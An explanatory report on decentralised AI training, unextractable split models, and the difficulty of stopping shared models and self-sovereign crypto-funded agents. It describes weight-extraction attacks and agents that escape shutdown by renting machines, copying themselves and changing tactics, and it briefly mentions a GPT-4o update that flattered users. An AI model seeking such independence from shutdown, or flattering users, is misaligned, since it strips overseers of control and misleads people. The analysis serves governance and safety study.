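A new machine first downloaded a slightly outdated copy of its stage. It then spent 500 steps (about seven hours at this run's speed) catching up before its weights counted towards the average. A machine that failed two of any three consecutive averaging rounds removed itself. Around step 40,000 a large group of contributors left at once, and the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

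Per unit of rated computing power, Pluralis's run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips training Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model.

To assess the model's quality, which that figure doesn't measure, Avraham and colleagues compared its training error with that of a run on a reliable cluster, which did slightly better. The cluster run stopped at step 27,000 of 60,000. It used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much damage the compression did. In a test with about one billion parameters, the error of the compressed models matched that of a centralised reference over about 10,000 steps. This is encouraging, though 10,000 steps is a short run.

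| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What a participant holds | All the weights | One of seven stages |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Minimum hardware | Eight B200 chips | One GPU with 24 GB of memory |
| Outside contributors at once | Up to 20 | About 60 |
| Who decides whose work counts | A validator | A gatekeeper that Pluralis runs |

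### What Pluralis still controlled

Every machine had to pass a single gatekeeper, the *Authorizer*, which checked its hardware and connection, confirmed that its software was unmodified, and assigned it to a stage. The Authorizer then issued a signed credential that the other machines could check themselves. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could easily expel a machine by not renewing its credential. Only Pluralis could revoke a contributor's permission, and no outside body had a say in the decision.

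Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages and kept four machines in each middle stage. Only its machines calculated the averages, and they also saved copies of the stages to cloud storage for newcomers. The first and last stages accounted for 30% of the run's rated computing power. If Pluralis used the same kind of GPU in the middle stages, it supplied about 56% of the total.

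Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the outside contributors, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages, so it could apparently have assembled the whole model at any time. The researchers acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on particular Pluralis machines. They hope to build a protocol that needs no central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that nobody had yet achieved fully decentralised training, and neither of these runs achieved it.

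The gatekeeper will be difficult to remove, because splitting a model makes cheating harder to detect. Covenant-72B's validator could test whether each update improved the full model, but a contributor with only one stage of Pluralis-8B could not. Some training methods tolerate some malicious participants, but Long (2024) points out in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that these do not extend to split models. Agora instead relied largely on the gatekeeper's software check.

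### Why a split model can still leak

Pluralis wants to keep the weights from participants mainly for economic reasons. Long, who works at the company, argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough computing power to compete with the largest developers. Contributors would therefore receive a share in the model and earn money when people paid to use it. But a contributor who obtained all the weights could run the model more cheaply in a data centre and undercut everyone else, and then nobody would have much reason to contribute. To keep its value, the model has to be *unextractable*, meaning that no participant can feasibly assemble a usable full copy.

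Splitting a model among several parties does not by itself stop one of them from collecting all of it. An attacker could copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name to copy a different stage, and repeat this until they had every stage. Early in training, the weights change fast, so the attacker's older pieces would soon be out of date. The weights of a finished model don't change, so pieces copied weeks apart would still fit together.

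### Making the pieces incompatible

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to keep changing the model's weights in a way that leaves its answers the same. Suppose stage A ends by multiplying its signal by 2 and stage B begins by multiplying the result by 3, so together they multiply the signal by 6. Every so often, stage A multiplies its weight by a random number and stage B divides its weight by the same number, so together they still multiply the signal by 6.

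| Time | Random number | Stage A | Stage B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |

A thief who copies stage A at time 1 and stage B at time 3 gets 10 × 0.3, or 3, which is wrong. To correct this, the thief must multiply by both of the random numbers chosen in between, 4 and 0.5. Stage B received the 0.5 at time 3, so the thief knows it. The thief doesn't know the 4, because the thief had no access to either stage at time 2 and the honest machines deleted the number after using it.

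In a real model the weights form large grids of numbers (matrices), and the random number becomes a random *transform* of the whole signal. The procedure at each boundary between stages is:

1. The earlier stage generates a random transform and its inverse, which undoes it.
2. It sends them to the next stage.
3. The earlier stage folds the transform into its last weights, and the next stage folds the inverse into its first weights.
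4. Both delete the transform.

The best transforms are rotations in thousands of dimensions. A rotation preserves the length of the signal, so rounding errors build up slowly. With transforms that stretch some directions more than others, the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of changes.

Transformers, the standard design for language models, offer further protection through *skip connections*, which carry a signal around a layer as well as through it. Because of these connections, some of the weights in each stage depend on the transforms at both of its boundaries. An attacker therefore can't match the stages in pairs and join the pairs later, and has to align every stage to the same point in time.

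Long and colleagues tried this on two small language models. After 10,000 changes to the transforms, the models' predictions were practically the same as before, as long as the software kept a high-precision copy of the weights. Changing the transforms every 30 seconds made the one-billion-parameter model about 3% slower and used 10% more GPU memory and 0.1% more bandwidth. Training took 1.6% longer and used less than 1% more memory. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover three and a half days of service, and a year would take about a million. Their error analysis suggests that the model would still work after a year, but they have not run it for that long.

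### What an attacker would need

An attacker can convert stolen pieces between neighbouring periods, because each machine has access to the transform its own stage has just used. An attacker who captures every stage within three consecutive periods can therefore convert all the pieces to match the middle period and recover the whole model.

Suppose the attacker owns a fraction *p* of the machines and the system runs *R* copies of each of *S* stages. If the system reassigns machines at random each period, the attacker's chance of holding a given stage at some point in three periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(3*R*). The chance of holding all the stages is that probability raised to the power *S*. The table applies these formulas to a pool of 1,000 machines, with ten stages, five copies of each and a new transform every 30 seconds.

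| Attacker's share of machines | Chance of success within a day | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 79% |
| 5% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

Without transforms, all three attackers would almost certainly succeed within a day, so the transforms help a great deal against the smallest attacker. But the transforms would fail long before dishonest participants became a majority. Running more copies of each stage protects the system when machines drop out, but it also gives the attacker more chances to succeed.

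These odds are pessimistic because they assume that machines are constantly reassigned at random. Long and colleagues propose keeping each machine at one stage and making newcomers wait for at least two changes of transform. An attacker could not then move one machine quickly between stages, and would need many machines that happened to be assigned to the right stages at the same time. This should help considerably, but how much depends on how well the system detects one person posing as several newcomers.

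An attacker with mismatched pieces could also try to repair them with more training. When the researchers joined mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting model at first predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to nearly the original's standard took at least 60% of the data needed to train a model from scratch, and a slightly higher standard took about 80%. An individual could not afford that much training for a very large model, but a rival company or a government might, and could find a saving of 20–40% worthwhile.

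Nor do the transforms prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

### Attacks on a model in use

A split model is slow to answer one person because it writes one token at a time, and every token has to pass through all the stages. If each of seven hand-overs took 28 milliseconds, the median delay for contributors to Pluralis-8B, these delays alone would limit the model to about five tokens per second. Long and colleagues cite a similar figure, six tokens per second, for an earlier system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model across volunteers' machines. That is fast enough for a conversation, but slow for an agent that has to read and write thousands of tokens. The system can serve many users at once, which increases its total output but doesn't shorten each user's wait.

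Public use also creates an opening for attackers. If the same text passes through the model at two different times, the signals at a given boundary differ only by the transforms applied in between. An attacker who records both signals can calculate the missing transform if the text is long and varied enough. The researchers consider this impractical because the system sends random data to different machines. That is convincing for training, when the weights are also changing, but once the model serves the public, the attacker could be a customer. They could submit the same long document at both times and repeat the request until it reached their own machines, which might not take many tries with only five copies of each stage. The researchers also propose looking for machines that send unusual signals, but the attacker's machines would be working normally.

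### What the guarantee depends on

Someone has to assign machines to stages, enforce the waiting period and stop one person from posing as fifty participants. In the Pluralis-8B run, the gatekeeper controlled admission and assigned the stages. A corrupt operator of the gatekeeper could place allies in every stage at once and extract the model without working out any transforms, though ordinary participants could not extract it. Several organisations could share the gatekeeper's signing key through threshold authorisation.

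Backups are another weak point. To recover from a crash, a network has to keep copies of all its stages saved at the same moment. Those copies fit together into the full model, so anyone who can read them all has it. The operators could encrypt each stage's backup under a different key and give the keys to separate holders.

Pluralis-8B did not have this protection, as far as its published settings show. They list no changing transforms and give AdamW as the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, so the software can't convert the average when the transform changes. Long and colleagues used a different optimiser, Muon, to train models up to the size of GPT-2 XL, and ran their experiments on single machines. Nobody has yet combined the transforms with the compression that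 made Pluralis-8B practical and shown them working on a large model across strangers' computers.

The researchers warn that if the design worked as planned, nobody could inspect the weights or disable them. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would be shut out of the model's internals, just as a thief would. The design also contributes to the no-off problem, since no single party could halt the model. The researchers suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results. This could catch a model that often behaves badly, but probably not one that does so only when given a particular instruction.

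### How far behind is internet training?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ *FLOP*, or arithmetic operations. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the leading models was growing about fivefold a year. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close around 2031.

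Epoch AI doubted that internet projects would catch up this decade. It was optimistic about the technical problems but more sceptical that the projects could gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have trained a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The roughly $30 billion invested in Bitcoin mining equipment would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that internet networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

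The two 2026 runs did not narrow the gap. Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is below Epoch AI's range for the earlier runs. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is near the top of the range. Epoch AI already knew of that run, which was under way in December 2025. If the largest internet runs continued to grow 20-fold a year, one would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, some 25 times as much as Covenant-72B. Other projects may have grown faster than these two.

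People tried to join Pluralis's run from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those never got in, mostly because the run was full. Even if all 612 had joined with one typical contributor's GPU each, their combined rated speed would have been less than a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates a leading data centre achieves in practice.

Payment might attract far more compute. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining doesn't use the kind of arithmetic that AI training needs, so the comparison shows what incentives can do, not how much hardware is available for training. Long points out that the owners of large data centres could also join a paid network. They could supply the missing compute, but an owner who contributed even 5% of the network's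 machines might be able to extract the model.

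## Who can stop a system that has no owner?

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model can switch off the servers, but if thousands of people each run part of a shared model, none of them can stop it alone. Long calls this the *no-off problem* and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the collectively trained models he proposes.

### Why a shared model keeps running

A model split into stages works as long as the machines still online hold at least one copy of every stage. Losing every copy of a single stage would stop it, so Long is too pessimistic in writing that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. The number of owners who must leave depends on how many copies there are. The table gives the chance that a ten-stage model survives if each owner decides independently whether to stay.

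| Chance that each owner stays | 5 copies of each stage | 100 copies of each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 15% | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | Almost 0% | 94% |

A small network would probably stop if most owners left, unless somebody had saved the missing stages. A large one could lose 95% of its machines and keep running, though it would serve far fewer users.

Owners also have a reason to stay, because they earn money when people use the model. Each departure might leave more paid work for the rest. Long adds that a very capable model could persuade people to contribute new machines, even without being self-aware.

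He suggests paying to ruin a dangerous training run as a last resort. Some networks would check only a sample of contributors' work and destroy the deposit of anyone they caught cheating. A government could keep joining such a network, submit harmful updates and accept the lost deposits. This sabotage would fail if the network could easily check all the work, and cutting the communication lines might then be the only option. It also wouldn't affect a finished model, which no longer accepts updates, and a rival could use it to disrupt the training of a harmless model.

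### Does shared governance lower the total risk?

Long nevertheless expects collective training to make AI safer overall. If schools adopted AI tutors built on today's leading models, a handful of firms would use secret methods to shape how pupils think about subjects such as oligopoly. In a collective project, the data and methods would be public, and small countries could own part of a model they could not afford to build. Nobody could remove the model's safeguards without the other participants' agreement. Long also thinks developers would race less once they saw that pooling their compute gave better results.

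Most of these benefits concern who shapes a model, and they do little to help anyone stop it. Public training data might help outsiders notice a danger sooner, but those outsiders would still have to persuade the owners to leave. Shared governance could even make stopping harder, because the people who must agree are the ones who earn money from the model. The argument about racing assumes the pool will be larger than any company's compute, but training over the internet is still far from that. Long gives no estimate of how much each risk would rise or fall, so his claim about the total risk is a judgement.

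A company's off switch helps only if the company is willing to use it, and OpenAI struggled to retire GPT-4o even though it controlled every copy. But a court can order one company to act, whereas to stop a shared model, it might have to find and compel thousands of owners in dozens of countries.

### Four deployments compared

Stopping a system, patching it and recalling it are different powers, and the way a developer deploys a model determines who has each.

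| Deployment | Who can stop it | Who can patch it | Who can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hosted model | The company, or a government that can compel it | The company, for all users at once | The company, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Open-weight model | Each operator, for its own copy | Anyone, but only for operators who accept the patch | Nobody |
| Unextractable shared model | Enough participants to leave one stage without a machine | The participants, under their own rules | The participants, by deleting every copy of a stage |
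| Agent with its own keys and funds | Whoever supplies its model or machines, until it can replace them | Its deployer, if the design allows it | Nobody, if sealed hardware holds the keys |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

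Governments still have some influence over open-weight models, because the chips needed to run one at scale are mostly in data centres, where a regulator can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network would remove that opportunity too, and Kryś and colleagues know of no clear solution.

### Giving a model away

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to cut people off, so users no longer depend, in Pettit's terms, on a doorkeeper. The release of DeepSeek R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Users can rely on this freedom because nobody can reverse the release.

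The harm from open release is also permanent. People have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. So although open release spreads power, one company makes that irreversible decision for everyone.

Such decisions matter more as open models catch up with closed ones. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have done little to keep this knowledge out of reach. But each new developer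 can make the same argument, and no one can take back the accumulated releases.

The safeguards therefore have to come before publication. Casper and colleagues recommend a staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its mind. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. One filtering method used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive.

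### Agents that pay their own way

A *blockchain* is a record that many computers maintain together, and whoever has the secret key to an account on it can spend the money there. An AI agent can have such a key, and secure hardware can let the agent create the key and seal it inside the hardware, so that the person who launched the agent cannot extract the key or sign in the agent's place. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such agents "sovereign" and gives Spore.fun, launched in 2024, as a working example. Its agents issue their own digital tokens to pay for computing and create successor agents. Hu and Rong count five generations and say that the original deployers cannot inspect the agents, seize their funds or shut them down.

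*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with its own wallet still needs a model and a computer, and whoever operates those can turn them off. If every copy of an agent depends on one company's API, that company can stop them all. No single company can do this to an agent that runs an open-weight model on rented machines, so each open release also removes a possible way to stop agents.

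*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the stages by which an agent becomes harder to stop. An ordinary agent halts when its sponsor cancels its credentials. If it earns enough to cover its costs, it no longer needs a sponsor, but its hosting company can still shut it down. Once it can rent machines and copy itself onto them, hosts can stop it only by removing copies faster than it makes new ones. A fully *self-sovereign agent* would also rewrite its own code and change its tactics when platforms tried to block it.

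Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, partly because agents could not reliably earn enough to cover their running costs. The shortfall may be small. The paper cites one agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. Those figures come from different systems, so they don't prove that any agent could break even.

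Profit may keep some agents controllable for a while. A developer who wants the earnings will probably have its agents share a wallet, and can cut off their funds by withdrawing the money. *AESP* (2026) adds more control by letting agents trade at machine speed only within limits that a human sets and cryptography enforces. But a developer who wants an unstoppable agent can choose another design.

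For those cases, Qu and colleagues suggest freezing an agent's funds, holding its deployers liable and watching for software that rents machines automatically. Freezing funds is difficult because, as they also say, nobody can disable a crypto wallet on the blockchain itself. But exchanges and hosting companies can refuse an agent's money. When governments imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, its transaction volume fell sharply because intermediaries complied, even though the code kept running.

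### Undoing the DAO theft

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a blockchain with no owner, reversed a large theft. Ethereum runs *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move money automatically. One of them, called The DAO, pooled investors' money to fund start-ups. On 17 June an attacker found that its withdrawal function could call itself again before it had finished, and used this to collect the same money many times over. Ethereum's founder, Buterin, explained the attack that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). The attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $50 million (Curry, *Limitations of Trust and Legitimacy in Blockchain*).

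No authority could return the money, though Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers did "steal the money back" in part. The DAO's code imposed a waiting period before the attacker could withdraw anything. Ethereum's developers used that time to prepare a *hard fork*, a software change that splits a blockchain in two if some users refuse it. The new version would move The DAO's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

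The Ethereum Foundation, which employed many of the developers, said it could not make this decision. But it also wrote Geth, a program that many people used to run Ethereum, and had to choose whether Geth would adopt the fork by default. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) announced that an online poll called carbonvote would settle the default. The poll weighted votes by how much ether each voter held. About 87% of the vote favoured the fork, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019).

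The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had secured; roughly 85% of *miners*, whose computers add entries to the record, adopted it (Buterin 2016, *Hard Fork Completed*). Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. The Foundation put its resources behind the new chain (Buterin 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

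A minority kept the old chain and named it Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, its supporters accepted that rescuing the investors "felt right" at first. But they objected that a record guarantees nothing if a majority can rewrite it, and that Ethereum had promised programs no third party could interfere with. They also complained that the developers had called carbonvote unofficial and then relied on it. Their distrust of the poll had some basis, since Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) later presented working software for buying carbonvote votes.

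So a system without an owner can reverse a disaster, but the conditions in 2016 were unusually good. The waiting period kept the money in a known place, and a respected foundation could coordinate the response. The loss was also just an entry in a record that people could correct. If the attacker had leaked private messages instead, no fork could have made them secret again.

Even then, the fork didn't stop the old chain. Ethereum could tolerate this because a currency loses much of its value when most people abandon it. An AI model remains just as capable if most of its users leave, so a dangerous one could still do harm in the hands of the 15% who refused to stop.

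Users may also be less willing to intervene again. In 2019 Buterin asked on Twitter how large a theft would justify another such fork, and 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said intervention is never acceptable, according to The Defiant. A powerful company can also use a fork against other users. Curry describes how users of the Steem blockchain froze the voting power of tokens belonging to the company Tron, and how Tron and its partner Steemit then undid the freeze with their own fork.

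### Writing the rules into the protocol

The DAO's rescuers had to improvise after the theft. Hu and Rong would rather build limits into the *protocol*, the shared technical rules that participants' software must follow. They compare these limits to a barrier down the middle of a road, which works whether or not a driver knows the law. Such limits could help when nobody can identify an agent's operator or the operator can no longer control the agent.

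ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, provides public registries of agents. An agent that hasn't registered cannot build a reputation or be found by customers there. ERC-8183, another draft Ethereum standard, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. Neither standard can restrain an agent that does business elsewhere.

Hu and Rong set four conditions for governing by protocol:

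- *Legitimacy*: the people who write the rules need proper authority to do so. In ordinary regulation it comes from a legislature, but a protocol's designers may have no such mandate.
- *Contestability*: people need a way to challenge and revise the rules, such as an upgrade process, a fork or a sunset clause.
- *Transparency*: the designers must explain in plain language what the rules do and what trade-offs they involve. Publishing the code is not enough.
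- *Non-domination*: no designer, wealthy token-holder or machine operator may use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others.

The DAO fork did well on contestability, because dissenters could keep the old chain, and fairly well on transparency, because the Foundation published the specification and the code. Its legitimacy was weaker, because a hurried poll gave the richest holders the most votes. The Foundation could not force anyone to accept the fork, but it had considerable influence through Geth's default setting.

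Contestability conflicts with the ability to stop a dangerous AI system. Participants who may leave with a working copy whenever they disagree can also leave when the others vote to shut the model down. If they can't leave, whoever controls the shutdown rule has power over all of them. Hu and Rong accept that protocols give power to the makers of secure hardware, the people who maintain the software and the bodies that certify it. Regulators can find these parties more easily than they can find anonymous operators, but the public may have less say over them than over a government agency.

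### Shutdown votes and expiring credentials

A shared model's participants could agree in advance to stop it by majority vote. But votes take time. Curry recounts that a routine update at Compound, a financial service on Ethereum, exposed up to $162 million to theft. People noticed the mistake early, but the rules required several days of voting before anyone could fix it. Turnout is also a problem, because it is below 2% in nearly half of organisations run by such votes. With turnout that low, a rule requiring half of all participants to vote for a shutdown would almost never stop the model. The voters would also be the people the model pays, while those it endangers might have no vote.

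With a sunset clause, low turnout would stop the model instead of leaving it running. In Long's design, users need a credential to get answers from the model, and these credentials could expire each month unless 60% of participants voted to renew them. With 2% turnout, the model would stop in the first month. Participants would probably respond by letting software vote for them, which would defeat the purpose of the clause.

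Expiry also works only if the machines enforce it. Owners could change their software to accept expired credentials, much as Ethereum Classic's miners rejected the fork. If 15% did so, a ten-stage model with five copies of each stage would almost certainly stop, but one with 100 copies of each would keep running. Tamper-resistant chips could make expiry much harder to ignore, but whoever signed the renewals could then stop the whole network.

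A signer with this power would have central control over renewals only. It could threaten to withhold one unless the owners changed the model to suit it, but it could not retrain the model itself or read users' messages. Threshold authorisation among independent signers would make that threat harder to carry out, as would an all-or-nothing rule like the one in Buterin's plan for chip permits. Participants would then depend on a group of signers rather than a single company, and the group's power would be narrower.

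Pluralis could shut down the Pluralis-8B run only because it controlled the credentials and two of the stages. If the company replaces its gatekeeper with a protocol that needs no coordinator, no single party will be able to halt such a run unless the protocol gives someone that power.

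## Does replacing one powerful system with many limited agents spread control?

A shared model can become hard to stop because it runs on many owners' machines. Another approach is to divide the work among many agents instead of building one powerful system. Each agent has a narrow task and only the permissions that the task requires, so a faulty translation agent could produce bad translations but couldn't move money. This limits what each agent can do, but not necessarily what the agents' owners can do.

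### Services instead of a single mind

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this approach *Comprehensive AI Services*. At the time, many researchers pictured advanced AI as a single *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do any task people routinely do. They pictured it pursuing its own goals and improving itself. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of bounded services could do the same work. Some services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any system rewriting itself.

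Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, because that knowledge improves translations. But it would still only translate text. If its developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would use its computing power for translating, and long-term plans would serve no purpose.

Ngo (*Comments on CAIS*, 2019) agreed that AI services would surpass people at many tasks before a single general system did, but expected the services to converge on something like one goal-directed agent. Today's agents don't fully match either description, because the same general-purpose model often does many narrowly defined jobs.

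In his report on AI services, Drexler says that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that faster progress could concentrate capabilities. He also recommends central learning for some services. If every self-driving car sends its experience to one developer, the whole fleet can learn from millions of miles a day. This improves the driving, but it also lets a single developer decide what all the cars learn.

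### General ability from a network of lesser agents

Limited agents can do more together than any of them can alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. Suppose somebody wants a financial analysis of a company. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B finds news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income figures, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

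The main reason to expect such networks is cost. Leading models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose cheaper specialized agents that are good enough. Shared communication standards let those agents find and delegate work to one another. The network's abilities might grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. Developers mostly test their systems in isolation, so the jump might go unnoticed.

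One premise of the hypothesis, that single agents are limited, has weakened. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Single agents can now do much longer tasks, so one system might reach general ability before any network does. Even so, general systems would probably hire and trade with one another, and would need rules for doing so.

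### The rules of an agent market

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to do business in a controlled market with four layers of defence. The first is the market's own rules. The second is a set of safety standards for each agent, including a reliable way for overseers to shut it down. The third is monitoring by people and software for dangers that the rules miss. The fourth is external law, which assigns liability, requires insurance and limits monopoly. The researchers acknowledge that these layers give strong protection only if they mostly fail for different reasons.

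Under the market rules, each of the four agents working on the financial report would need an *identity* before it could do any business. An identity is a cryptographic key listed in a central directory and tied to a verified legal owner. If agent A created a helper, the helper would also have to be traceable to an owner. A court would then know who owned each agent and could be held responsible, although it might struggle to decide which of the four owners had caused a false figure.

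Each agent would also register a *role*, which determines its permissions. Agent C, the document reader, could query the database of filings but not run code. Agent D could run code, but its data requests would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway.

*Insulation* separates the whole market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agent B would search through approved channels, and a person would check the report before anyone traded on it. Complete insulation would be safest, but it would make the market nearly useless, because the agents' work is valuable only if it affects the outside world.

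For high-stakes jobs, an agent would have to deposit a *stake*, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The stake might have to be large. If agent B's owner could earn $50,000 by leaking the client's plans and had a 20% chance of being caught, the stake would have to be above $250,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Stakes of that size would favour rich owners, who could afford to take on many jobs at once.

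*Circuit breakers* would slow or stop trading when something went wrong across the market. If transactions between agents suddenly multiplied, the market could raise its fees, restrict the fastest agents or pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Other rules limit the build-up of power. The market would quarantine an agent that took too much computing power or created new agents too quickly, and would put it on a strict quota. Owners and groups of agents that accumulated too much would face extra inspections or taxes. It is also difficult to keep these limits effective while the agents learn from one another. The limits apply only to computing power inside the market, so a company with a vast data centre elsewhere could still use it to train the next model.

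### Who runs the market?

Someone has to keep the directory, set the thresholds for the circuit breakers, operate the gateways and decide whether an agent was negligent. An organisation that did all of this could refuse to register a rival's agents, confiscate their stakes or pause everyone else's business. On Pettit's account, it would dominate the agents' owners even if it treated them fairly. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central enforcement, but they warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture the enforcement system and turn it against others.

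Secrecy would make such abuse harder to detect. The researchers would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents, because an agent that knew a circuit breaker tripped at 1,000 transactions a minute could stop at 999. But the owner of a suspended agent could not then tell whether the operator applied the same rule to everyone. An outside auditor with access to the rules could check, as long as the operator did not choose the auditor.

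Putting the market on a blockchain would still leave owners dependent on whoever could change the blockchain's rules. Ruan would record agents' identities, contracts and disputes on the NetX blockchain and use the NetX token for stakes and anti-monopoly taxes.

The operator's powers could be divided, with one body keeping the directory, another running the circuit breakers and a third hearing appeals. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene, and they suggest that licensed auditors and insurers compete to provide oversight. Competition between markets could also restrain an operator, but only if agents could take their identities and reputations with them when they moved. Owners who had to rebuild their agents' reputations from nothing would probably put up with a lot of bad treatment before leaving.

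### Many agents, one controller

Even a fairly run market would not disperse control if one company owned most of the agents in it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government funded, classifies deployments by who governs the agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree to common rules and none can direct the whole system alone. In *open environments*, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

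One controller can run many agents cheaply. A leading model is expensive to train, but its developer can spread that cost over millions of copies, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Tomašev and colleagues list copying among the advantages of digital agents. Copies are less likely to pursue conflicting goals, and a coordinator can communicate with all of them directly, without layers of managers. A leader planning a coup would value the same features, because human managers might refuse to take part.

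The table shows how control over 1,000 agents depends on who runs them and whose model they use.

| Arrangement | Who can change what the agents do | Who can stop them all |
|---|---|---|
| One company runs 1,000 copies of its own model | The company | The company |
| 1,000 firms each run an agent on one company's hosted model | Each firm for its own agent; the model's developer for all of them | The model's developer |
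| 1,000 firms run different models in one market | Each firm for its own agent; the operator, by changing the rules | The operator, but only inside the market |
| 1,000 firms run different models on the open internet | Each firm for its own agent | No single party |

In all four cases, narrow permissions reduce the damage that one faulty or stolen agent can do. But whoever assigns the permissions can also combine them. In the first arrangement, the company could at any time give a single agent both agent C's access to data and agent D's ability to run code.

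### Does a team need a boss?

Control would be easier to spread if agents could work well together without a central coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. In *independent* teams, each agent worked alone and the software simply joined their answers together. In *centralised* teams, an orchestrator agent assigned and checked the work. In *decentralised* teams, all the agents exchanged messages until they reached a consensus. *Hybrid* teams had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents.

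The table gives average scores on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can read filings while another searches the news, whereas planning in Minecraft, a building game, suits a single agent because each step depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, although every agent had instant access to both.

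Averaged over all six sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. Teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer ones exceed that success rate on more tasks, so the advantage of teams may have shrunk.

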